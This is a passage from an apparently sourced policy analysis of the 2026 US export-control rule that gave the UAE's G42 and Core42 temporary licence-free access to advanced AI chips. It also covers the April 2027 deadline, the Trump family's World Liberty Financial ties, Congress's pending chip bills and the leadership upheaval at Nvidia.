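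That exception, called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), covers some military items, commercial satellites, and equipment for uses such as desalination and nuclear power. In most A:5 countries, BIS relies on trust in the state, but in the UAE it vets each recipient. Squire Patton Boggs links this vetting to the fact that the UAE, unusually for a country with its new status, belongs to none of the four international agreements behind the rest of Group A. Just Security wrote that the UAE had joined the same category as longstanding NATO allies, which is true of the group but overstates what an ordinary Emirati company gained.

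AI chips needed special treatment because their licence requirement depends on the country group. BIS had been enforcing it for countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5, unless they were also in A:5 or A:6. Moving the UAE from D:4 to A:5 would therefore have removed the requirement for exports to every buyer in the country. BIS kept the requirement by two legal routes (Baker McKenzie, 2026). It added the UAE by name to the regulation for the less powerful controlled chips, but for the most powerful ones it only announced in the rule's introduction that it would keep enforcing an existing requirement.

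That existing requirement comes from Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS abandoned in May 2025 but had not formally rescinded by July 2026, according to Covington. If BIS rescinds the rule without replacing it, the licence requirement for the best chips going to the UAE would probably disappear too. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress on 14 July that the administration no longer planned to replace the rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

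The rule also left unlisted Emirati companies worse off than many foreign competitors. Covington notes that buyers in countries outside D:1, D:4 and D:5 can generally get advanced chips without a licence, subject to restrictions on who uses them and how. An unlisted company in Dubai still needs a licence, even though the UAE is now in a more favoured group than many of those countries.

### Who still needs a licence

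To ship chips without a licence, an exporter must check that the list includes both the "ultimate consignee", meaning the party that finally receives the shipment, and every end user. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* that approving the buyer alone is not enough.

Core42 has its own entry on the list, so it can receive any number of AI chips without a licence until 6 April 2027. It can't use STA for other controlled goods. Core42 rents out computing, and it is unclear whether its customers count as end users. If they did, it could serve very few customers with its licence-free chips, because the list is so short. BIS more likely uses the term for those who receive the hardware, because US rules have generally treated renting a chip differently from exporting it.

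BIS approved G42 "including" its unit G42 Cloud Technology, but did not extend the approval to all of G42's subsidiaries. BIS did not name Khazna, G42's majority-owned data centre operator. Khazna can presumably house chips that belong to Core42, but might need a licence to receive its own.

BIS left the addresses blank in both companies' entries. A note to the list lets approved recipients take delivery at any of their addresses in the UAE, but it refers only to STA, which neither company can use. The omission of chips looks like a drafting mistake. If BIS meant the note to cover chips as well, G42 could spread them over several sites to protect them from Iranian attacks without applying for new licences.

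OpenAI's subsidiaries can also receive AI chips without a licence, and their approval has no expiry date. OpenAI is one of eight American companies on the list, along with Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and X.AI. BIS approved all eight and their subsidiaries. These companies can also use STA, which lets them import equipment such as thermal cameras to guard a data centre.

This difference could affect who owns the chips at Stargate UAE. Until April, G42 can take delivery of chips for OpenAI to use, because both are on the list. If G42's approval lapses, the same shipment would need a licence, even though OpenAI remains approved. OpenAI or Oracle could avoid the licence requirement by taking delivery themselves, provided G42 was not also an end user. Stargate could keep growing without G42's exemption, but G42 would have less chance of owning the chips.

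A cloud company in Dubai that is not on the list still needs a licence, as it did before July. Ordering the chips through Core42 would not remove that requirement, because the company would still be the end user. Aleria, for example, has ordered Nvidia systems for the UAE and is not on the list. CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026), last checked on 26 August, shows the same names as in July.

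**MGX**, the AI investment company, needs a licence too, but BIS "intends to favorably review" applications involving it. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* (2026) warns exporters not to mistake this for being on the list. Each sale still needs an application, so BIS can set a quantity and attach conditions. BIS did not explain why it treated MGX differently from G42.

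UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, have approval to receive chips without a licence, and that approval does not expire. BIS excluded state-owned companies and government contractors from it. This seems to prevent G42 from continuing after April by having an Emirati ministry import the chips and hire it to use them. G42 would probably count as an end user, so the ministry's approval would not cover it.

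### How to join the list

A company in the UAE can apply by asking BIS for an advisory opinion, a formal ruling on how the regulations apply to it. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. Approval can cover chips, STA or both. BIS has five more days to tell the company the result and, if it is approved, start adding its name. The Defense Department has no formal role in the procedure.

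BIS says it will weigh US national security and foreign policy interests case by case, including the applicant's track record and ability to comply with the rules. It does not specify what an application should contain, but Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) suggests sending details of the company's compliance programme, organisational structure and planned use of the chips.

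Thirty days is a short time to investigate a data centre company's owners, customers and security. A company that applied on the first day should have had an answer by mid-August. The list had not grown by late August, but that doesn't show that BIS had rejected anyone. There may have been no early applicants, or BIS may still have been adding them.

### What happened to the 35,000 ceiling and the conditions

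BIS set no limit on how many chips a listed recipient can receive, and did not mention the November ceiling in the rule. That ceiling limited what G42 could buy under its licence, so it presumably does not apply to chips that need no licence. Just Security goes further, writing that state-backed companies like G42 can now buy "millions of AI chips" without the security conditions on earlier shipments.

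That is probably the right reading of the regulation, but BIS has not confirmed it. Limits could also come from the May 2025 agreement between the two governments, whose full terms are not public. BIS described licence-free access as consistent with that agreement. If the agreement sets an annual number of chips, American officials could still hold G42 to that number.

G42 could not use millions of chips by April, since the first phase of its campus was not known to be running by mid-November. It could more realistically use the exemption to fill that phase, which would take about 68,000 GB300s beyond the November approval and cost roughly $2 billion to $2.7 billion.

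The old licence cap may never have limited G42's shipments. Just Security reports that only the "first batch", of unknown size, had reached the company before the rule changed. Production queues, money and unfinished buildings were probably greater constraints than the cap.

The licence conditions are harder to settle because G42 received some chips before the rule and may receive others after it. The rule does not release G42 from promises it made to get the earlier chips, so those conditions probably still apply, while later chips come without them. G42 could then have two racks in the same hall but have to report to BIS on only one. Running both under its Regulated Technology Environment (RTE) would be simpler, but for the newer rack this would be G42's choice unless another agreement requires it.

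Licence-free chips remain subject to BIS's general restrictions on end users and end uses. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a company that is headquartered in China or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is, even if the chips are going to an office in Dubai. BIS's May 2025 policy on training AI models for Chinese companies still applies, but it covers only models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Morgan Lewis adds that an exporter can't deliberately ignore warning signs, because "knowing" about a violation includes being aware that one is highly probable.

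Just Security argues that the rule also removed limits on remote access from China, because those limits were conditions of licences that G42 no longer needs. If that is right, the gap is serious, because the general restrictions do not cover commercial models. Commerce had new rules on remote access by late November, which may have closed part of the gap.

BIS also lost a means of enforcement, because it can punish a company for breaking a licence condition but would find it harder to punish G42 for dropping a voluntary safeguard. Its main leverage over G42 is now the list. G42 must ask BIS by April either to recognise it as American or to renew its approval, so it has good reason to keep its safeguards until then. Morgan Lewis expects the security frameworks that some Emirati companies built for earlier licences to shape what Washington asks of others.

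### The April 2027 deadline

The exemption for G42 and Core42 lasts 270 days. Some summaries give the wrong end date. Egan and colleagues put it at 10 April 2027, while Morgan Lewis mistakenly adds the 270 days to 6 April instead of counting them from July.

BIS describes the deadline slightly differently in two parts of the rule. In the introduction, it says that if the companies "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April, they will have to apply for approval to keep their status. The regulation itself doesn't mention becoming a U.S. company, and under a note to the list, the approval expires automatically on 6 April unless BIS gives notice otherwise. On a strict reading, G42 would need that notice even after a change of ownership.

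According to the introduction, G42 can remain an Emirati company and still keep its exemption by applying through the same advisory opinion process as anyone else. To be sure of an answer before the deadline, it would have to apply by about 2 March. If BIS refused, G42 could still buy chips, but it would need licences again. The regulation has no special provision for orders that G42 places before 6 April and receives afterwards. The company therefore has an incentive to get its chips delivered early, although storing them in an unfinished data centre would waste much of their value.

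The rule does not define "U.S. company", as Morgan Lewis and Squire Patton Boggs point out. The term could refer to where a company is registered, where it has its headquarters or who owns it. BIS calls the eight American companies on the list "U.S.-headquartered", but it's unclear whether BIS used a different phrase for G42 on purpose. G42 could register a holding company in Delaware within days, but selling most of the group to Americans would take much longer, and its current owners would lose control.

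According to Just Security, Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become a US company "mostly owned by U.S. investors". That suggests the US government is considering who owns G42, but BIS did not write the promise into the regulation.

### Talks about selling G42

On 15 July, within days of the rule, the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors. In early September, Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the company was holding exploratory talks to raise billions of dollars.

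On 4 September, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to TNW. Another option was a new entity in the United States. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said G42 had made no final decision. A G42 representative said the company did not comment on confidential discussions or potential transactions. By early December there was no known announcement of a sale, a new American entity or an extension from BIS.

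These reports may all describe one plan, since new American shareholders could bring G42 both the billions and an American majority. They may also describe separate plans, since G42 could raise the money from minority investors and decide who controls the company later.

The two options Bloomberg described might not both satisfy BIS. A majority sale would make G42 mostly American-owned, but its headquarters might not be in the US. A new US entity could be registered in the US but still owned by Emirati shareholders. It might also hold only the chips and the cloud business, leaving G42's other work under Emirati ownership. An investor would want to know which definition of "American" BIS will use before paying for either arrangement.

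American ownership would probably be more secure than an approval with an end date, but TNW overstates the difference when it argues that such ownership is attractive because it is the only structure that doesn't need renewing. The list is an administrative measure that the United States can revise quickly, as Squire Patton Boggs point out, so BIS could also remove an American G42 from it or give the company new conditions.

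Becoming an American company would also hurt G42's business. G42 sells encryption software that shields customers' data from the US Cloud Act, and it would find it harder to present itself as an alternative to American cloud providers. The Emirati government may also not want foreign owners to control a company so close to the state.

In early December, with about four months left until the April deadline, an extension or a renewed approval looks easier to complete in time than the sale of a majority stake. A signed agreement to sell might help G42 persuade BIS to grant one, even if the sale closes after April. G42 has already shown it is willing to make concessions for chips by dropping its Chinese suppliers and offering American officials a view of how customers use its clusters.

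### Why BIS changed the rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave mostly military reasons for the rule. The United States had named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, a status that only India held at the time. BIS's press release announcing the rule, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), also credited the country with supporting US national security interests, "including Operation Epic Fury", the American name for the campaign against Iran. The rule describes the UAE's part in the campaign as a "key role" but gives no details.

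These reasons fit the changes on drones and military equipment better than the ones on chips. A country under Iranian attack can use drones to defend itself, but its help in a war does not show that a data centre company can keep Chinese customers off its servers. For the chips, BIS relied mainly on the May 2025 agreement. It said the UAE had reaffirmed its commitment to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure, the issue that had held up licences in 2025. BIS also praised the UAE's export controls and its commitment to preventing diversion.

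In the rule, BIS puts Emirati direct investment in the United States at "over $1 trillion" but does not say how it arrived at this figure. It may include money the UAE had promised but not yet spent, such as part of its $1.4 trillion pledge.

The war may have influenced the timing in other ways. Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, approached the White House after it began, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by TNW. The administration probably wanted to reward a vocal supporter and get the AI investments moving again, according to Just Security, which could find no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on China or Russia. On the day BIS announced the rule, Senator Elizabeth Warren objected in a statement from the Senate Banking Committee (2026), pointing to the financial ties between Tahnoon and President Trump's family.

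BIS did not explain why it gave G42 only 270 days. Officials may have wanted chips to ship immediately without giving an Emirati company permanent access before settling who would own it.

### How the terms compare with Saudi Arabia's

In November 2025 the United States gave G42 and its Saudi rival Humain the same allowance and, Bloomberg reported, the same broad security and reporting requirements. Humain may have been ahead for a while, since it received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025, according to Just Security, and the UAE didn't announce its first batch until May 2026.

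The July rule ended that equality by exempting G42 but not Humain, which still needed a licence for its chips and had to accept whatever ceiling and conditions the licence set. The rule also gave American companies no new exemption for Saudi Arabia, so Microsoft could bring chips to Abu Dhabi without a licence but not to Riyadh. The requirements for Qatar and Kuwait did not change.

Humain had advertised plans for 600,000 chips over three years, about 17 times its November allowance. Under the rules in force in July, it would need further licences for nearly all of them.

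Just Security expects Saudi Arabia, other Gulf states and Israel to ask for similar terms, and doubts that Washington can keep favouring the UAE. Morgan Lewis expects the rule to become the template for other partners in the region. Squire Patton Boggs is more cautious, noting that the rule does not indicate whether BIS intends to use the model elsewhere.

BIS could easily use a similar list of approved names for other countries, but the reasons it gave for the UAE would be harder to apply elsewhere. Those reasons included a formal defence partnership, a role in the Iran war and a promise to match investment. A government that wants the same access may have to offer something comparable, and its AI company may also face a deadline to become American.

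## The dispute in Washington over the sales

Critics in Washington say the chip sales give too much computing power to a foreign state, and that President Trump's family has profited from dealings with the buyers. Supporters reply that selling chips keeps a rich partner tied to American technology. In early December 2026, Congress was close to adding new chip controls to its annual defence bill. Most were aimed at China, and none was known to cancel G42's exemption.

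### The case for selling

Supporters of the sales assume that the UAE will build large data centres whatever Washington decides. David Sacks argued inside the White House that refusing chips would push Gulf countries towards China. The Commerce Department presented the November 2025 approval as a way to extend American dominance in AI. Jacob Helberg of the State Department saw G42's monitoring plan as a potential model for other partners. In their view, selling the chips gives Washington, rather than someone else, a chance to set security terms.

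Mohammed Soliman makes a fuller version of the argument in his January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute. He describes the competition with China as a "compute marathon", in which the country with the most computing power gets the most capable AI. He argues that the United States has to add capacity in partner countries as well as at home to build more than China. American cloud companies could use Gulf data centres to serve customers in Asia and Africa. Soliman calls the 35,000 chips modest beside the roughly 500,000 needed for a gigawatt of data-centre capacity, and thinks the approval matters more as a legal route for much larger sales.

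So far there is little evidence that China could have replaced the American chips. Huawei's offer to the UAE in 2025 was small, and China seems to have relied heavily on smuggled American chips, so it probably had few good chips of its own to spare.

Supporters can reply that Huawei will improve, and that large Gulf orders would help it do so. That is a good reason to keep the UAE as a customer over the next decade, but a weaker one for approving any particular number of chips now or dropping the licence requirement.

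Supporters also say that American companies will run much of the capacity. The licences issued in autumn 2025 roughly fit the four-fifths share reportedly planned for these companies. Their licences were reportedly worth several billion dollars. If the total was $3 billion and each chip cost $29,000 to $40,000, the licences covered about 75,000 to 100,000 GB300s. G42 was licensed for 35,000, so the American share would have been around 70%. This rough estimate can't be extended past July 2026, when the main buyers stopped needing licences.

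The promise that Gulf money will pay for American data centres is the hardest to check, because neither government has published a list of projects. Some Emirati computing projects in the United States are publicly known. Core42's campus in New York State and the chips Aleria plans to run in the United States, which would draw about 17 megawatts, would together use more power than G42's approved chips need. But Core42's campus was already running in 2025, so it may not be new investment made in return for chips, and it isn't known whether the Commerce Department counts either project towards the promise.

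The Emirati investors will own part of what they build and expect to earn a return on it, so even the investments that can be traced are not payments to the United States. The country still gains construction work, tax revenue and computing capacity, but American investors might have paid for some of the same data centres anyway.

### The case against selling

The simplest objection is that advanced chips are scarce, so a chip that goes to Abu Dhabi is one that an American company can't buy. Soliman's argument depends on partner countries adding to total computing power. If chip production is the limit, selling to the UAE only moves computing power from one place to another. But if the limit is electricity or finished buildings, Abu Dhabi could use chips that would otherwise wait for a site in the United States.

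G42 has emphasised Abu Dhabi's energy supply, but a year after the approval no opening had been announced for its own campus. The shortage argument has limited force against selling 35,000 chips but is much stronger against supplying the full campus, which would need millions.

Critics also worry about sending a strategic resource to a state that could move closer to China. *American National Security for Sale*, a 2026 report by the Democratic minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee, cites the Financial Times in saying that US intelligence officials reportedly caught G42 providing American technology that improved China's missiles. The article's headline refers to "UAE technology" and attributes the claim to "Biden spies". The intelligence is not public, and the allegation does not concern the chips approved in 2025.

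The last strategic objection is that Washington loses leverage once the chips are installed. BIS controls a chip through its export licence until the chip ships. After that, BIS can punish the buyer or refuse future sales, but it can't easily remove a working cluster from another country. G42 could keep using its full allowance to train a powerful model even if relations with Washington then broke down.

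Washington has lost some of its leverage over G42, but not all of it. Chips age quickly, and an owner that wants to keep up has to buy from American suppliers again every few years. It also needs their software updates and replacement parts in the meantime. The July rule weakened Washington's position more than the first delivery did, because BIS no longer approves each new batch, though it still decides whether G42 stays on the list. But American companies will depend on the campus more as it grows, which would give them their own reasons to oppose cutting it off.

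The strategic case arguably supports selling to the UAE in stages, with Washington checking security and investment before each stage. The November approval came close to this. The July exemption is harder to defend on the same grounds because it set no published limit on quantity.

### The World Liberty Financial stake

Trump and his sons launched World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company, in September 2024. Steve Witkoff, who became Trump's envoy to the Middle East, and two of his own sons were also founders. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for about $500 million. The Wall Street Journal revealed the purchase on 31 January 2026.

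Senate Banking Democrats base their account of the deal mainly on press reports. After Trump announced Witkoff's appointment in November 2024, Witkoff travelled to the UAE for a crypto conference and met Tahnoon. About a week after the trip, two entities called Aryam Investment 1 appeared, one in Delaware and one in Abu Dhabi. Aryam signed the deal a few weeks later. Trump family entities reportedly received at least $187 million up front, and the Witkoff family at least $31 million.

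The purchase also connected the management of G42, which was seeking American chips, to World Liberty, a business that was enriching the president's family. Peng Xiao, who made the January 2026 forecast, and Martin Edelman, G42's general counsel, joined World Liberty's board. Another G42 executive, Fiacc Larkin, became World Liberty's chief strategic adviser while keeping his job at G42.

In May 2025, World Liberty announced a second deal, in which MGX, the Emirati AI investment company, would use World Liberty's digital currency, USD1, to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance. USD1 is a stablecoin, a token meant to stay worth one dollar. Its issuer holds a dollar or a safe asset for each token and can keep the interest. The Senate staff cite a Bloomberg estimate that a 4% yield on $2 billion would bring in $80 million a year, with about $30 million going to the Trump family.

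The staff say the deal raised World Liberty's "market capitalization" from $127 million to over $2.1 billion. Those figures seem to measure the USD1 in circulation rather than the company's value, since adding $2 billion of tokens to $127 million gives the second figure.

The report then lists ten events from March 2025 to February 2026 as policy actions benefiting the UAE. Four concern chips for the UAE: the end of the Diffusion Rule, the preliminary agreement on 500,000 chips a year, the approval for G42, and G42's announcement of its security framework. The others include a $1.4 billion arms sale, the end of a US lawsuit against Binance, and a pardon for Binance's founder. The list stops before the July rule, arguably the largest favour to G42.

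Some of the entries are weak evidence of a favour to the UAE. The Diffusion Rule covered most of the world, and many American companies wanted it rescinded. G42 made its security announcement itself, although the State Department praised it. The report's summary also refers to "overturned convictions" of crypto companies, but the details describe a dropped civil lawsuit and a pardon for one man.

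The staff write, at their most cautious, that the decisions "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme, but the report's cover says that the UAE and China "benefited from Trump family corruption". The report cites no message, witness or document showing that anyone offered the investment in return for chips. Democrats are the minority on the committee and can't issue subpoenas alone, which limited their ability to find such evidence.

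The report includes no replies from the people it accuses or from the Emirati government. World Liberty has denied that the investment had anything to do with chips, and says neither Trump nor Witkoff took part in the transaction. The White House says that Trump's children manage his assets in a trust and that he has no conflict of interest. Such a trust can keep Trump out of business decisions, but his family still gains when World Liberty does.

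The order of events does not prove an exchange. If Tahnoon had bought chip approvals in January 2025, G42 might have expected better treatment that year. It missed the first round of licences, and the approval it received ten months after the purchase fell well short of the reported plan. Saudi Arabia's Humain got the same allowance, though the Senate staff describe no Saudi stake in World Liberty. Officials also gave strategic reasons for selling to the Gulf.

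None of this rules out an exchange either. A payment can buy access or goodwill without buying a particular decision, and in July 2026 the UAE got terms that Saudi Arabia did not. Even without a bargain, an official has a conflict of interest when their family can gain or lose money from a relationship the official manages for the public. On the reported facts, both Trump and Witkoff have such a conflict.

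Commerce approved the chip sale to G42 more than two months before the public learned of the stake. The secrecy made the problem worse because members of Congress who questioned the sale in 2025 could not ask whether the people approving it knew of the investment, or whether anyone connected to World Liberty had stayed out of the decision.

### What Congress could change

Congress has tried to tighten chip controls through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. Congress has passed the bill every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers often attach measures that might not pass alone. In 2026 they tried to add the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act.

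The AI Overwatch Act deals mainly with China. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026), which offered the measure for the House defence bill in June, would require a licence for any advanced AI chip going to a company that is based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in a "country of concern". The list includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, but not the UAE. A shipment to G42 would therefore need no new licence under this part of the bill, but a shipment to a Chinese company's office in Dubai would.

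BIS would have to refuse those licences for the most powerful chips, including the GB300. Mast's text sets no end date for that ban. The ban in the Senate version would last 18 months, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

Mast's text would also create a category of "trusted United States persons", companies that could send chips to most countries, including the UAE, without a licence if they kept ownership and control of them. Oracle or Microsoft might qualify and could then rely on a law, which is harder to change than BIS's list. The exemption would not cover chips owned by G42, even if OpenAI used them.

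Becoming an American company might not be enough for G42, because Mast's text bars a trusted company from putting most of its total computing power outside the United States. G42 would need at least as much capacity in the United States as in Abu Dhabi and all other foreign locations combined. The text caps ownership only by holders from countries of concern, so Emirati shareholders would not count against the cap.

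BIS would have to consider extending the exemption to some allied countries, but the UAE would not be one of them. Mast defines an ally as a country that was in Group A on 1 January 2026, and the UAE joined that group in July. The cut-off date was probably not a response to the UAE joining, since the April Senate text of the *AI OVERWATCH Act* has the same date.

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the version negotiators were considering in December also targeted Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres. This provision could matter more to the UAE than anything else in the bill, because it could apply to Core42's customers even though the chips never left Abu Dhabi. Its effect would depend on wording that was not yet public and on how far Commerce's own new rules on remote access already go.

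The Chip Security Act would affect UAE shipments directly. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would require advanced AI chips going to any foreign country to have a "chip security mechanism", a way to check that nobody has illegally diverted them. The requirement would apply despite the July exemption, because it does not depend on whether an export needs a licence.

The mechanism could be an on-site audit, a regular statement from a trusted company that it can account for every chip, or a location check over the network. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could also record each exported chip's location and current end user, and demand this information from anyone involved in the sale. This could turn some of G42's voluntary promises into legal duties.

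The law would come too late for many of G42's chips. Commerce would have a year after enactment to write the final rule, so a bill signed in December 2026 might not take full effect until December 2027, eight months after G42's exemption ends. The bill applies to exports of chips and transfers within a country, so it would not clearly cover chips already in Abu Dhabi.

Huizenga's text would give critics only part of what they want. It requires a check for diversion, which a chip would pass if it stayed in place while a Chinese customer used it. The text does not direct Commerce to require features that hinder how a chip works, and it lists a "kill switch" as an example of such a feature, so Washington would know more about installed chips but gain no new power to turn them off.

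The MATCH Act covers the machines that make chips and would place no direct requirement on chip shipments to the UAE. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) says the act would cut off foreign equipment, servicing and technical support to facilities run by five Chinese companies, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. Allied governments would have 150 days to show progress toward matching controls before the Commerce Department acted alone. According to Faisal, negotiators later softened the servicing ban so that companies such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML would need American permission instead.

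The MATCH Act could still affect the argument over the UAE. If it works, Huawei will find it harder to make good chips in large numbers and to offer them to the Gulf. The threat that Abu Dhabi will buy Chinese chips instead would then be less persuasive in Washington.

All three measures had strong support in both parties but were not yet law in early December. According to a July news report posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, they would be in a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill, and House Foreign Affairs had advanced versions of each. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, while the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee.

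Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, was the main remaining obstacle. He first signalled his support on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal, relaying Bloomberg, wrote that Scott's approval was the last one needed because House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures. Negotiators had not released the final text by 4 December. Both chambers still had to pass the bill and the president had to sign it, so the details taken from the June amendments could change.

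Last-minute changes are a real possibility. In 2025 the Senate passed Banks's GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over those in China and other adversary countries. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and the final defence bill left it out.

### The upheaval at Nvidia

Nvidia was in a weaker position to fight the bills in 2026. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset, according to PBS News. The board reinstated him on 23 November, less than two weeks after he left, and said his return posed no national security risk, NPR reported.

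While he was gone, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) reported two researchers' views on what his departure would mean for the region. Soliman thought the G42 and Humain deals would survive because they rested on agreements between governments, but would lose some momentum. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, expected Nvidia to honour its contracts, pay more attention to compliance and announce fewer big deals.

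Huang's return removed the immediate concern about his personal ties to Gulf leaders, but Winter-Levy's forecast about compliance still held up. Nvidia announced its tracking requirement for foreign cloud companies a week after he returned. The timing suggests that pressure from Washington mattered more than who ran the company.

The episode also helped the bills' supporters. Hancock reported that the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, urged Congress to pass them, and that John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, called for chip controls in the defence bill. Scott approved the bills shortly before a Senate Banking hearing on 3 December, at which Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Banks, who had fought Nvidia over the GAIN AI Act, challenged Huang over the company's apparent change of position, according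 to Faisal.

There is no public sign that the upheaval delayed a shipment to G42. The company did not need a new licence at the time, so more cautious officials had no G42 application to delay. Humain, which had announced plans with Nvidia in October to install around 27,000 chips, was more exposed because it still needed licences for its imports. Greater caution in Washington would matter most to G42 in 2027, when BIS decides whether to renew its approval.
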